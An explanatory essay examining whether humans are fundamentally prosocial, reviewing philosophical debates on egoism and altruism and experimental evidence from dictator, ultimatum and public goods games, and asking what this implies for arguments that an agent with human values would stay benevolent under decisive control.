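# Whether humans are fundamentally prosocial, and what the evidence can tell designers of value-aligned AI

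## What does it mean to call humans fundamentally prosocial?

Prosocial behaviour is behaviour that benefits others, whatever its motive. Examples range from giving directions to donating a kidney to a stranger. People in every society share food and divide labour, as Silk and House (2011) note in *Evolutionary Foundations of Human Prosocial Sentiments*, and they often cooperate with people who are not relatives and cannot repay them. Economists, psychologists, biologists and philosophers disagree about why people do this and, often, about what the terms mean.

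Some writers on artificial intelligence now rely heavily on the claim that humans are fundamentally prosocial. They argue, roughly, that because most people are kind to strangers, a value-aligned system (an AI system that acts on values its designers or the public would endorse) could take its values from human conduct. They also conclude that an agent with human values, whether person or machine, would treat everyone well even if it held decisive control (power so great and secure that no one else can check or remove its holder). Seth Herd's *Extreme Concentration of Power over ASI* (2026) defends a guarded version of this argument for human rulers, on the ground that most people are "net prosocial" in good circumstances.

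The premise is about people who live among neighbours who remember how they behave, employers who can fire them and courts that can jail them, while the conclusion is about an agent that faces none of these constraints. Whether the conclusion follows depends on what sort of kindness people have and what it means to call that kindness "fundamental".

### Behaviour, motive and fitness

In *Psychological Egoism*, an entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joshua May retells a story about Abraham Lincoln. Lincoln was arguing that everyone is ultimately self-interested when he broke off to save some piglets from drowning. His companion took this as a refutation, but Lincoln replied that he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left them. The rescue was prosocial behaviour, if pigs count as others. But if Lincoln was right about himself, his motive was not altruistic, because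 an altruistic motive is a wish for another's good for its own sake, not as a means to one's own.

Wanting something "for its own sake" means wanting it as an end, not just as a means to something else. *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* (Doris, Stich and colleagues, 2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains this with an example. Someone wants an espresso, believes that the best one is on Main Street, and so wants to go there. The desire to go to Main Street is instrumental, because the person has it only for the sake of the coffee. Chains of such desires have to start somewhere, and the desires at the start are called ultimate desires. Psychological egoism is the view that all our ultimate desires are self-interested. Psychological altruism is the view that at least some of them are for someone else's well-being, so one genuine case would refute egoism.

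Both views could be false, though. A vengeful person may want an enemy harmed even if it means being harmed too, and that desire aims at nobody's good. Bernard Williams imagined a madman whose ultimate wish was for a chimpanzees' tea party in a cathedral. More ordinarily, someone might return a lost wallet because they believe people ought to return lost wallets. If they have no further reason, their motive is neither egoistic nor altruistic, and we can expect it to change if their idea of what people ought to do changes.

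Biologists define altruism by its effect on reproductive fitness, the number of offspring an organism can expect. According to Okasha (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, an organism behaves altruistically when it lowers its own fitness and raises another's, whatever its intentions. A sterile worker ant, which leaves no offspring and spends its life tending the queen's, is an extreme example, though it presumably has no motives at all. A mother who nurses her sick child purely for the child's sake has an altruistic motive, but her care usually raises her own fitness, so it usually isn't altruistic in the biological sense. Adopting an unrelated child out of love is prosocial and altruistic in both senses, because it helps the child, is done for the child's sake, and lowers the adopter's own fitness.

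The two senses are easy to confuse, but how a desire evolved does not determine what it is a desire for. Thirst may have evolved because it helped our ancestors reproduce, but a thirsty person still wants water. Some popular writing on evolution is therefore wrong to treat all apparent kindness as disguised selfishness because natural selection produced it. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson go further and argue that selection probably gave parents real concern for their children. They reason that a parent who ultimately wants only pleasure will look after a child only while believing that this is the most pleasant thing to do. Such beliefs can fail, and a parent who simply wants the child to thrive does not need them. Other philosophers dispute this argument, but it is enough to show that egoism does not follow from natural selection alone.

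Economists mostly talk about social preferences instead. Fehr and Charness (2023), in *Social Preferences*, describe people who will sacrifice money to help or hurt others for the sake of fairness, or to raise what a group earns in total. In symbols, let π₁ be a person's own payoff and π₂ the other player's. A selfish person ranks outcomes by π₁ alone. Someone with a social preference ranks them by a function U(π₁, π₂) of both. A simple form, for a person who is better off than the other, is

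U = (1 − β)π₁ + βπ₂

where β is the weight on others. Suppose β is 0.3. Handing over a dollar then changes U by −0.7 + 0.3 = −0.4, so this person keeps it. If each dollar given up brings the other person three, the change is −0.7 + 0.9 = +0.2, and the same person gives, at least while still ahead. So a fairly small weight can look like stinginess or like generosity depending on the price of giving. (Herd's optimism leans on this, since he expects absolute power to make generosity very cheap.) The equation is silent about why the person puts any weight on π₂. A shopkeeper who wants customers to be happy because happy customers come back would fit it too.

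### Four readings of "fundamentally"

Someone who calls humans fundamentally prosocial may mean that prosocial behaviour exists in all societies, that it is inborn, that it rests on an ultimate concern for others, or that it persists once rewards, observers and sanctions are gone. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another.

Universality is the easiest to check, because ethnographers can look for sharing and helping wherever they work, and researchers can run the same experiment or survey in many countries. In *Altruistic, More than Reputational Concerns, Drive Legacy Motives, Values, and Aspirations Across the World*, Bae, Syropoulos and colleagues used survey data from over 900,000 people in more than 100 countries and found that respondents endorsed altruistic motives more strongly than egoistic ones. Respondents may have flattered themselves. The researchers reply that organ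 donors and other exceptional altruists scored higher still, which should not happen if everyone were just giving the approved answer. That is a fair reply, but ordinary respondents could still have inflated their answers somewhat. Some of the items counted as altruistic also fit that label loosely, such as personal growth, which is part of the scale of intrinsic aspirations.

Even perfect evidence that prosocial behaviour is universal would not show that it is innate. Every known society cooks, for example, but people have to learn how. Prosocial behaviour might likewise appear everywhere because every society has found that it must teach and enforce it.

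Two Confucian philosophers of ancient China disagreed about whether prosociality is inborn. Mencius, in the fourth century BCE, asked his readers to imagine suddenly seeing a child about to fall into a well. He thought anyone would feel alarm and pity, and not out of a wish to win over the parents or earn the neighbours' praise. He took this feeling for a sprout of goodness that everyone has and must cultivate. Xunzi, a few generations later, held that human nature is bad. He thought people are born wanting gain and fight if they follow their inclinations. They become good through teachers, ritual and long effort, the way a craftsman steams and presses crooked wood until it is straight. Their views are closer than they sound, since both thought that people could become good and that it took work. The eighteenth-century English clergyman Joseph Butler held a view close to Mencius's. In his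 notes to the sermons on human nature, which Bible Hub reproduces, he claims only that God has implanted the "seeds" of good will in us and leaves us to grow them.

The modern evidence on this reading comes from very young children, from twins and from other primates. Toddlers who help before anyone could have taught them to would support Mencius, but it is hard to show that no teaching came first. Doris and colleagues point out that children who fetch things for an experimenter at eighteen months may already have been rewarded for helping at home.

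Most of the Western argument has been about ultimate concern. Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that "no man giveth but with intention of good to himself", though he assumed this more than he argued for it. One argument for this view is that every desire I act on is mine, and satisfying it pleases me, so I always act for myself. Butler, in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726), thought this a play on words. He held that if a man ruins himself to save a friend or destroy an enemy, we can call his motive self-love, but then we need another word for the cool pursuit of advantage, which is plainly different. Butler also argued that we must desire a thing before getting it can please us. We enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone only because we already have an appetite for food.

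Sober and Wilson pointed out that even if the pleasure of eating requires a desire for food, the egoist can say that this desire exists because of a deeper desire for pleasure. Nothing in Butler's argument rules that out, so he refutes one bad argument for egoism, which is useful, but not egoism itself. David Hume tried to shift the burden of proof. He asked what interest a mother could have in view when she ruins her health nursing a sick child, then dies of grief once the child's death frees her from that work. Hume thought we should take such motives at face value until egoists offer a convincing alternative. But May's entry gives appeals to common sense little weight because people are poor judges of their own motives, let alone other people's.

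Experiments can test egoistic explanations of helping by giving people an easier way to get the selfish benefit. If people help only to stop their own distress at the sight of suffering, they should help less when they can simply leave. If they help to avoid disapproval, they should help less when nobody will know that they refused. The psychologist Daniel Batson built a long research programme on designs like these. If people who feel for the victim keep helping, that counts against the egoistic explanation the design targets, but not against all of them. For example, people who believe that an all-seeing God punishes unkindness could still be helping to avoid punishment, even when no other person would know that they refused. These designs also don't rule out the possibility that people help because they are following a norm.

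The oldest treatment of persistence is in Plato's *Republic*, where Glaucon claims that a just man with a ring that made him invisible would behave exactly like an unjust one. Testing this claim requires cases where people can take things without being seen or punished: anonymous experiments, unwatched moments in daily life, and the records of people whom nobody could hold accountable.

Persistence and ultimate concern overlap, but they are different. A person whose helping earned rewards for years may keep helping from habit after the rewards stop, and the believer in the all-seeing God will be kind even when no other person is watching. A person who sincerely wishes for someone's good may also still not help if they have a stronger wish, such as avoiding a painful electric shock.

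The inference about decisive control requires persistence, because decisive control removes outside rewards, observers and sanctions. A disposition could be present in every society and every newborn and still depend on an audience. Ultimate concern for others would support the inference better, since a person who wants others to do well has a reason to keep helping them when nobody is watching. How well it supports the inference depends on how strong the concern is and whom it includes.

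### The games and what a selfish player would do

Much of the evidence comes from a few simple experiments with real money. Fehr and Charness explain that in each experiment one choice clearly earns the player the most, so a systematic departure from it points to some social preference. Participants usually play once and anonymously. This matters because a selfish person may cooperate in a repeated game to keep a partner cooperating, or give generously in public to gain a good reputation.

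In the dictator game one player divides a sum of money with another, who has no say. A selfish dictator keeps all of it.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and if the responder rejects the division, both get nothing. A selfish responder would accept any positive amount, so a selfish proposer who foresees this would offer the least possible, which is one dollar if they are dividing ten in whole dollars. A proposer who offers four dollars may be fair-minded, or may be selfish and afraid of a rejection. A responder who rejects one dollar gives clearer evidence against selfishness, because no selfish player would give up money to punish someone in a single round, though punishing the proposer is hardly kind.

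In the trust game, both players start with the same amount, say $10. The first player may send any part of it to the second, and the experimenter triples the amount sent. The second player then decides how much to return. If the first player sends everything, the second holds $40, and returning half leaves both with $20, twice what they began with. But a selfish second player would return nothing, so a selfish first player who expects this sends nothing, and both stay at $10.

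The prisoner's dilemma has two players who each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Okasha gives these illustrative payoffs, with the first player's listed first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 11, 11 | 0, 20 |
| **Defect** | 20, 0 | 5, 5 |

Defecting yields 20 instead of 11 against a cooperator, and 5 instead of 0 against a defector. A selfish player therefore defects whatever the other does, and two selfish players get 5 each when they could have had 11. Okasha measures the payoffs in offspring, where an economist would use money, so the same table becomes a puzzle about evolution. If half a population cooperates and partners meet at random, defectors average 12.5 offspring and cooperators 5.5. Cooperation can spread only if cooperators meet one another more often than they would by chance.

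A public goods game extends the dilemma to a group and lets people cooperate by degrees. Take four players with 20 tokens each. Each decides how many tokens to keep and how many to pay into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and shares it equally, so every token paid in returns 1.6 ÷ 4 = 0.4 to each player, the giver included. A player who pays in g tokens, when the whole group pays in G, ends with

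20 − g + 0.4G

Each token a player pays in costs that player a net 0.6 tokens and gives the other three 1.2 tokens between them. A selfish player therefore pays in nothing, however much the others give. If all four players do this, each finishes with the 20 tokens they started with. If they all pay in everything, the pot grows from 80 to 128 tokens and each finishes with 32.

The temptation is clearest when three players pay in everything and the fourth pays nothing. The pot of 60 grows to 96, and each player receives 24. The three contributors finish with 24 and the holdout with 44. The contributors are still better off than if nobody had paid, but they have seen the holdout do much better at their expense. Conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others do, are likely to cut back in the next round, so falling contributions in a repeated game do not by themselves show that most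 of the group was selfish.

Researchers also disagree about whether anonymity in a laboratory stops players from worrying about their reputation. Some hold that human psychology developed in small groups where almost everyone knew each other, so players may act as if others will find out what they did, even after the experimenter promises that they won't. Silk and House found no consensus on how much faint cues of being watched, such as a picture of a pair of eyes, affect play. They also stress that the games record choices but don't establish the psychology behind them. A dictator who gives away three dollars out of ten may wish the recipient well, may be following a rule about sharing, or may just want to avoid feeling mean. The transfer is evidence that some giving persists without an audience, but it doesn't show which of these motives was behind it.

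## How much do people give and cooperate in experiments?

*Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) pooled more than a hundred experiments and found that dictators gave away 28.3% of the money on average. It also found that 36% of them gave nothing, which implies that the rest gave about 44% on average.

Fehr and Charness put the usual gift nearer 20%. Part of the difference from Engel's figure probably comes from who receives the money, since Engel included games where it goes to a charity or to someone in need. People give more in those games, and over a fifth give away everything, according to Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues in *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes*. Engel's results have otherwise held up well. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *Dictator games*, records that Zhang and Ortmann reanalysed them in 2014 and disagreed on one important point, finding that dictators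 give less when they can also take money from the other player.

Proposers in the ultimatum game appear more generous. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers and found an average offer of 40.4%. Responders rejected 16.2% of offers. They would presumably have rejected more if the offers had been lower, because most responders reject offers of 20% or less, according to *Social preferences across different populations*, a meta-analysis of both games. In the first ultimatum experiment, in 1982, one responder gave up 1.20 marks rather than let the proposer keep 2.80.

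A selfish proposer who knows that responders often reject low offers has good reason to be generous. If responders accept $2 out of $10 half the time and $4 nine times in ten, offering $2 earns the proposer $4 on average, while offering $4 earns $5.40. Dictators' gifts can't be rejected, so the gap of 12 to 20 percentage points between their gifts and proposers' offers roughly indicates how much fear of rejection raises ultimatum offers.

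### Why cooperation declines

In public goods games, many people start by cooperating and then stop. Fehr and Charness describe a single-round game by Mari Rege and Kjetil Telle in which players contributed 34% of their money when their contributions stayed private. But when a group plays a fixed number of rounds, contributions in the last round are often extremely low.

This could mean that players started out confused or nice and learned that free riding pays, or that they were conditional cooperators from the start. To find out, Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr in 2001 asked each player how much they would pay in for every possible average contribution by the others, and made the answers count for real money. About half of the players wrote down amounts that rose with what others gave, and about a third wrote zero throughout. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*,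 reclassified more than 7,000 people from 17 replications and found a similar pattern. Conditional cooperation was the most common type and free riding was frequent, but hardly anyone cooperated unconditionally. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022) put 38.8% of participants in a group who match the others' average contribution one for one, or nearly so.

A single free rider can drive contributions toward zero even when everyone else exactly matches what the others give. In a hypothetical group of four players with 20 tokens each, three contribute the average of what the other members gave in the previous round, and the fourth never contributes. If the three matchers start by contributing all 20 tokens, each sees an average of (20 + 20 + 0) ÷ 3 = 13.3 and contributes that in round two. In round three they contribute 8.9. Their contributions shrink by a third every round, and by round ten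 each gives about half a token. Someone who saw only the tenth round would think all four were selfish, though the three matchers would have kept contributing everything if the fourth had done the same.

Gächter and Christian Thöni got round this problem by measuring how willing each person was to cooperate, then grouping similar people together. Groups of the most cooperative people kept contributions close to the maximum, while groups of selfish people contributed the least. In ordinary mixed groups, cooperation lasts longer if players can pay to punish free riders, partly because the threat gives selfish players a reason to contribute. So a lot of the cooperation in these games is real but fragile, and depends on who else is in the group.

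### A weight for being ahead and a weight for being behind

The same people often give in dictator games, which helps the recipient, and reject low offers, which harms the proposer. A single positive weight on others' payoffs cannot explain both. Fehr and Charness therefore use two weights. When a person is ahead or level, the formula is U = (1 − β) × own payoff + β × other's payoff. When the person is behind, α replaces β.

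A selfish person has α = β = 0. An altruist has at least one positive weight and no negative one. Someone averse to inequality has a positive β and a negative α, so they will pay to help a person who has less and may also pay to reduce the payoff of a person who has more. An envious or spiteful person has at least one negative weight and no positive one.

The formula with β yields a simple rule about the price of giving. Someone who is ahead can give up one unit so that another person receives m units. The unit given up costs the giver 1 − β, and the m units received are worth βm to the giver. The change in U is

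βm − (1 − β) = β(1 + m) − 1

and this is positive when β > 1/(1 + m), as long as the giver is still ahead afterwards.

If m = 1, so that the other person gets what the giver loses, β has to be above 1/2, which means the giver must care more about the other person's money than about their own. If m = 3, a β above 1/4 is enough, and if m = 999, a β above 1/1000 is enough.

Salvatore Nunnari and Massimiliano Pozzi averaged 297 estimates of these weights from 41 articles. Fehr and Charness report that the mean β was 0.337, which means that the average person will give up one unit if the other person gains about two or more. In dictator games alone, the mean was 0.387, and a gain of 1.6 units would be enough. In strategic games, where players are more likely to see each other as opponents, the mean fell to 0.214, and the other person would have to gain 3.7 units.

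Herd's hope that an absolute ruler would be generous depends on prices more like 999 to one, where others gain 999 units for each unit the ruler gives up. At that price, nearly any positive weight on others' welfare (β) is enough, but a weight of zero is not, and a negative weight is worse. Laboratory tests are poor at telling these cases apart, because an experimenter who offers only a few coarse prices will call a person selfish whether their β is 0.001 or zero.

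The mean α was −0.434, which fits what responders do in the ultimatum game. A responder who accepts x dollars out of ten, where x is less than five, gets

1.434x − 0.434(10 − x) = 1.868x − 4.34

Rejection leaves both players with nothing, so U is zero. The responder therefore rejects any offer below about $2.32. Most responders in experiments behave roughly this way, but this is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because estimates of α come partly from strategic games like this one.

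### How many people are selfish?

To sort individuals into types, Rudolf Kerschbamer has participants choose repeatedly between an equal split and various unequal ones. Someone who is just indifferent between $10 each and $11 for themselves with $6 for the other person, for instance, has a β of 0.2. Similar choices in which the other person comes out ahead reveal α. Fehr and Charness collect results from several studies that used this test, all with real money and anonymous partners. These are some of them, in percent:

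| Sample | Altruistic | Averse to inequality | Envious or spiteful | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 students, Poland | 48.5 | 11.9 | 9.8 | 28.7 |
| 280 students, Germany | 29.3 | 9.3 | 1.8 | 58.3 |
| 885 people, Denmark | 47.1 | 23.2 | 8.6 | 20.0 |
| 1,000 people, United States | 27.5 | 41.9 | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| 2,794 people, Germany | 13.4 | 64.8 | 14.0 | 5.0 |

Some rows fall short of 100 because a few people fit none of the four types.

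Between 29% and 58% of students count as selfish in these experiments, compared with 5% to 20% of people in samples of the general population. Much of the older evidence comes from students, so it probably understates how many people care about what others get.

The exact share of selfish people depends on the method, though. Three other studies, two Swiss and one Danish, used an algorithm to group similar people instead of fixing the types in advance. They found an altruistic cluster, an inequality-averse cluster and a "predominantly selfish" cluster, which held between 15% and 33% of people. The 33% figure came from Denmark, where Kerschbamer's test had given 20%. Someone who gives only when it costs very little may count as an altruist on his test but be placed in the selfish cluster here. By either method, selfish people are a minority, as Fehr and Charness conclude.

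But "not selfish" includes many preferences that are not kind. In the large German sample, the inequality-averse and the envious together make up nearly four-fifths of participants. Most of them would give up some money to make a richer person poorer, if the cost were low enough. In the American sample, the two groups make up half. These people do have social preferences, but whether those preferences lead them to help or harm others depends largely on who has more.

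Altruists, by contrast, can be glad to see someone else pull ahead. In one task by Charness and Matthew Rabin, students chose between 400 units each and 375 for themselves with 750 for the other person. Half took the 375. Because the giver ends up behind, the 1/(1 + m) rule applies to α instead of β, and this choice requires an α above 1/15. The choosers were students, and economics and business students in particular tend to put a group's total earnings ahead of equality. In a study by Fehr, Michael Naef and Klaus Schmidt, students of other subjects and junior bank employees mostly preferred equality.

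### Fair people in a selfish-looking market

Many people seem to dislike unequal outcomes, yet they readily accept them in markets. Experimenters can produce the same acceptance by adding a second responder to the ultimatum game. If both responders accept the proposer's offer, chance decides which of them gets it. If only one accepts, that one gets it. With two responders, proposers offer much less, and responders reject low offers far less often.

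Fehr and Charness show that this can happen without any change in people's preferences. Two responders might hate inequality so much that each, alone with a proposer, would refuse anything under 40%. If the proposer offers them 3%, a responder who expects the other to accept can't prevent the unequal outcome, because the proposer will keep 97% either way. By refusing, that responder would get nothing while the other got the 3%. So both accept, just as two people who cared only about money would.

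If several proposers compete for one responder, they bid against each other until the responder gets almost everything. A proposer who thinks this is unfair can hold back, but another will then make the winning bid.

Fair-minded people can also make selfish people look fair, as when a selfish proposer offers four dollars for fear of rejection. Inferring people's motives from the results of a market or negotiation is therefore risky. People may end up with a harsh outcome because they had no way to bring about the fair one they preferred, or with a fair outcome largely because somebody had the power to say no.

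### Where the formula goes wrong

The two-weight model explains a lot for something so simple, but it makes the plainly false prediction that people in an ordinary dictator game will give either nothing or half. Each dollar given is a dollar received, so giving one changes U by 2β − 1, whether it is the first dollar or the fifth. If the dictator's β is below 1/2, every dollar given lowers U, so the dictator keeps all ten. If β is above 1/2, every dollar given raises U until the two players have five each. Giving more would put the dictator behind, and few people put a weight of more than half on someone richer than themselves. The model therefore can't explain why a dictator would give three dollars.

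A curved function does better. Alexander Cappelen and colleagues assumed that taking more than one's fair share gets more uncomfortable the further one goes. If y is what the dictator keeps, X the total and F the dictator's fair share, they write

U = y − γ(y − F)²/2X

where γ measures how much the person minds unfairness. Setting the derivative to zero gives y = F + X/γ. With ten dollars to divide, a fair share of five and a γ of 5, the dictator keeps seven and gives three.

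Cappelen and colleagues also allow for people disagreeing about what is fair. In their 2007 experiment, players invested money, with luck giving some of them twice the rate of return, and then divided what they had jointly produced. The researchers estimated that 43.5% of players thought an equal split was fair whatever each person had invested, 38.1% thought shares should depend on investments but not luck, and 18.4% thought people should keep whatever their own investment had produced, luck included. A lucky investor in this last group who keeps most of the money may be doing what they think is right. Fehr and Charness point out that researchers too often classify such people as selfish.

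In both formulas, the best way to divide the money doesn't depend on the size of the stakes, because multiplying every sum in the game by the same number multiplies U by that number too. Both formulas therefore predict that someone who gives $3 out of $10 will also give $30,000 out of $100,000.

### What happens when more money is at stake

Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, pooled 31 comparisons between smaller and larger stakes, with 3,233 participants. In ultimatum games, the share proposers offered barely changed with the stakes (by 0.02 standard deviations, where 0.2 usually counts as a small effect). Dictators gave a slightly smaller share when there was more to divide (0.14 standard deviations).

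The "high" stakes in these studies were mostly not high, so this result is less reassuring than it looks. In the median dictator study, the high stakes were $20, or 4.5 times the low stakes. Studies with a bigger gap between high and low stakes tended to find a bigger drop in giving, and the trend line of Larney and colleagues implies a moderate drop (an effect size of 0.44) if stakes rise a hundredfold. That line is based on only 18 results and the trend is statistically uncertain, so the true figure could be quite different.

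The steadiness of ultimatum offers as stakes rise is also weak evidence of generosity, because a proposer dividing a larger sum has more to lose from a rejection. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that the share offered fell slightly, by less than six percentage points between the smallest sums in their data and the largest, which came to 17.6% of a country's yearly income per head. Responders also rejected fewer offers when the sums were large and turning down the same share meant giving up more money.

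Brañas-Garza and colleagues offered much larger stakes than most experiments do. They told students at a Spanish university that they might win a lottery prize of €5, €100 or €1,000, depending on the group, and asked what fraction they would give to charity if they won. The students had to commit before the draw, without knowing the odds. On average, they pledged 48% of the €5 prize, 26% of the €100 prize and 22% of the €1,000 prize, so the amount pledged rose from €2.40 to about €220.

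Most of the drop came between €5 and €100. The further drop to €1,000 was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. About 21% of students gave nothing at €5, 35% at €100 and 18% at €1,000, a pattern the researchers say they cannot explain. They ran the €100 version online in the first week of Spain's Covid lockdown and the other two in classrooms, which may have contributed to the pattern. Around a tenth of students gave exactly half at every level. Very generous pledges became much rarer as the prize grew, with 37% of students pledging more than half of the €5 prize but only 4% pledging more than half of the €1,000 prize, including 2% who pledged all of it.

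So the people who give away everything in small experiments are mostly people for whom the sum is trivial, and a constant β does not describe them correctly. Still, €1,000 was about a month's income for a Spaniard of the students' age, and more than four-fifths of the students pledged some of it. Promising part of a prize one may never win is easier than handing over cash, which could have inflated the pledges in all three groups. The recipient was also a charity, usually a Jesuit one chosen by students at a Jesuit university, and people tend to give more to charities than to anonymous strangers. Fehr and Charness cite other-regarding behaviour at stakes of up to $10,000, but experiments on that scale are rare. Larney and colleagues found few studies of either game with stakes above $100.

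## Do these choices come from concern for others?

A weight such as β describes what people choose in a game. It measures concern for others only if players understand what their choices do and aren't acting for some other reason, such as to win the recipient's good opinion or relieve their own distress. Researchers have found reasons to doubt both conditions.

### Confused players

The decline in contributions in public goods games may come from conditional cooperators reacting to free riders, but it could also come from selfish players who misread the rules. Such players would contribute something at first, notice that it loses them money, and stop.

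*Revisiting kindness and confusion in public goods experiments* separated these explanations by replacing a player's groupmates with computers and telling the player so, which meant that contributing helped nobody. In *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022), 845 people at the University of Lausanne wrote down how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others, once with human groupmates and once with computers that contributed at random. On average they gave 34% of their tokens to groups of humans and 30% to groups of computers. About 83% gave the computers something. Only 7% gave more when humans gave more and gave computers nothing, as fair-minded people who understood the game would.

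Perhaps people are so used to cooperating that they do it even with machines. The Lausanne researchers answer that an instinct that misfires with computers could also misfire with anonymous strangers in a laboratory, so the games still wouldn't measure a considered preference. That seems right, though such a habit would still be worth knowing about. The layout may also explain some of the giving, since a table with a separate box for each level of contribution can give people the impression that their answers should vary. But when 64 people saw a table already filled in with zeros, 70% changed the entries and so paid to "help" computers.

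Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West use another control, the black box, which hides the other players. Players get 20 virtual coins a round and decide how many to put into a box, which returns an amount that depends on their input and on "chance". They are actually playing an ordinary public goods game with one another, and the "chance" is what the others put in. Players who don't know that anyone else is involved can't be acting out of fairness or kindness, so a steady decline in what they put in presumably comes from learning which choices earn more.

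Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, tested 216 people this way. In groups of three where each coin returned 0.4 to every member, inputs fell from 46% to 15% over 16 rounds, much as contributions do in ordinary games. In groups of twelve, or where each coin returned 0.8, inputs finished at about 50%.

The difference comes from how easily players can see the effect of their own choices. Suppose each of N players has one token, and a token paid in returns r to every member. A player's own decision can cost at most 1 − r, while the others' contributions can bring in up to r(N − 1). The player's influence, meaning the share of the range of possible payoffs that is under their own control, is therefore

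i = (1 − r) / [(1 − r) + r(N − 1)]

With r = 0.4, i is 43% in a group of three and 12% in a group of twelve. When i is small, other people's contributions affect a player's payoff much more than the cost of their own, so players learn slowly by trial and error. In Burton-Chellew and West (2022), *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, players facing the two harder boxes cut their inputs to around 30% when the game ran for 40 rounds.

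Burton-Chellew and West then compared 237 published public goods games with 17,940 participants. Contributions started at 49% on average and fell by 2.4 percentage points a round. They fell faster in games where i was larger, as the learning explanation predicts. The researchers argue that if conditional cooperators were only reacting to free riders, the speed of the decline should depend on who is in the group, not on the group's size or on r.

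But i has a second meaning that makes this result harder to interpret. Take an altruist who puts a weight of β on the combined gains of the other players. Contributing a token costs this person (1 − β)(1 − r) and is worth βr(N − 1) to them, so they contribute only if β is greater than i. A high i therefore makes contributing less worthwhile for anyone who cares about the others, as well as making the cost of a token easier to notice. Burton-Chellew and West tested models in which cooperators are more patient when contributions do more good, and these models fitted worse. But the models keep the proportions of cooperators and free riders the same at every value of i, and the altruist's need for a β greater than i is a reason to doubt that.

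However, people may not be very sensitive to how much their giving benefits others. In the one-round games reported in *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, contributions did not rise when each token produced a larger benefit, although only 2.8% of participants said they had not fully understood the task. This result fits better with people following a rough rule about contributing a decent share than with people weighing others' gains against their own costs.

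Kindness also doesn't easily explain the results of ten games in which each token returned more than one token to the player who contributed it. Contributing everything was therefore best for both the player and the group, yet the 255 participants initially contributed an average of 66% of their tokens. Confusion would explain this, and so would spite, since a player who holds back still ends up with more than those who contribute.

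### How much does confusion explain?

Some economists object that people may decide differently in games with computers or black boxes because these are different games. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) addressed this objection by keeping the ordinary game and changing only what players learned between rounds. They put 616 people into groups of four for nine rounds. Depending on their group, players saw only their own earnings, only their groupmates' contributions, both, or neither.

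Contributions fell from 49% to 18% among players who saw only their earnings, and from 47% to 29% among those who saw only contributions. They also fell faster when players saw both than when they saw only contributions. Anyone who understood the rules could have worked out their earnings from the contributions, so many players evidently did not understand the rules.

Burton-Chellew and Guérin's other claim, that seeing what others contribute has a negligible effect, is less well supported. Contributions fell 0.9 percentage points a round faster among players who saw this than among players who saw nothing. The difference was not statistically significant, but only 21 groups saw nothing, and the data are compatible with a difference of more than two points a round. Some players may therefore have been conditional cooperators who gave less because others contributed less than they had expected.

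The two researchers also asked participants whether a player who wants to earn as much as possible in a single round should take account of what others contribute. Only 25% correctly answered no.

Better teaching might clear up participants' confusion. *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants who were trained more thoroughly contributed significantly more to humans than to computers. On the researchers' own measure, at most 4% misunderstood the game. But *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (Strømland, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) points out that in one of the two experiments, 74% still got the question about maximising earnings wrong after passing a quiz on the rules. *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* (Fosgaard and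 Wengström, 2024) adds that Wang's team had no comparison group with ordinary training, so they can't say how much the extra training helped.

Two measures of confusion in the same experiment gave oddly different results, 4% and 74%. Perhaps people can pass a quiz without understanding much, or perhaps some take a question about what a player "should" do to be about fairness.

A more direct test is to tell people which choice earns them the most. In *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, the experimenters told about half of 93 students in Munich that contributing nothing would earn them the most whatever the others did, and explained why. Two-thirds of these students were still conditional cooperators, compared with 60% of students who got the usual instructions. In a repeated game, the students who were told contributed 7.5 tokens out of 20 on average, compared with 9.1 for the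 rest. This 1.6-token gap is not statistically significant, but without statistical adjustments the experiment could reliably detect only a gap of about 3.4 tokens or more, so confusion could still account for a modest part of the giving.

*Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) also supports a middle position. It compares an ordinary game with one in which players had very limited information, and concludes that simple learning cannot produce the pattern of contributions usually credited to conditional cooperators. Public goods games probably make people look kinder than they are, but nobody has established by how much.

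Confusion is a much poorer explanation of giving in simpler games. A dictator with ten dollars can see without practice that giving away three leaves seven, and a responder can see that rejecting two dollars costs two dollars. The Lausanne researchers do not claim that confusion explains behaviour in other economic games.

### Giving because someone expects it

Players in the dictator game know what their gift costs them, but they may be giving to look generous. An experimenter who hands someone ten dollars and asks how much they would like to give to a stranger strongly implies that they should give something.

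*Moral hypocrisy in economic games* (Caviola and Faulmüller, 2014) collects experiments that weaken such hints. In one, by John List, the dictator had $10 and the recipient $5. When dictators could give up to $5, 71% gave something, and the average gift was $1.33. When they could also take $1 from the recipient, 35% gave something, and the average gift was $0.33. When they could take up to $5, very few gave anything, and on average dictators took $2.48.

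A fixed weight on the recipient's payoff can't explain this. A dictator who gives money when taking is impossible seems to want the recipient to have more than $5, so adding an option that leaves the recipient with $4 shouldn't change the dictator's choice. Yet adding it halved the share of dictators who gave. The new option probably changed the meaning of giving nothing, which is the least generous choice possible in the ordinary game but a fairly restrained one when taking is allowed. Dictators still showed some restraint, since those who could take $5 took only about half of that on average.

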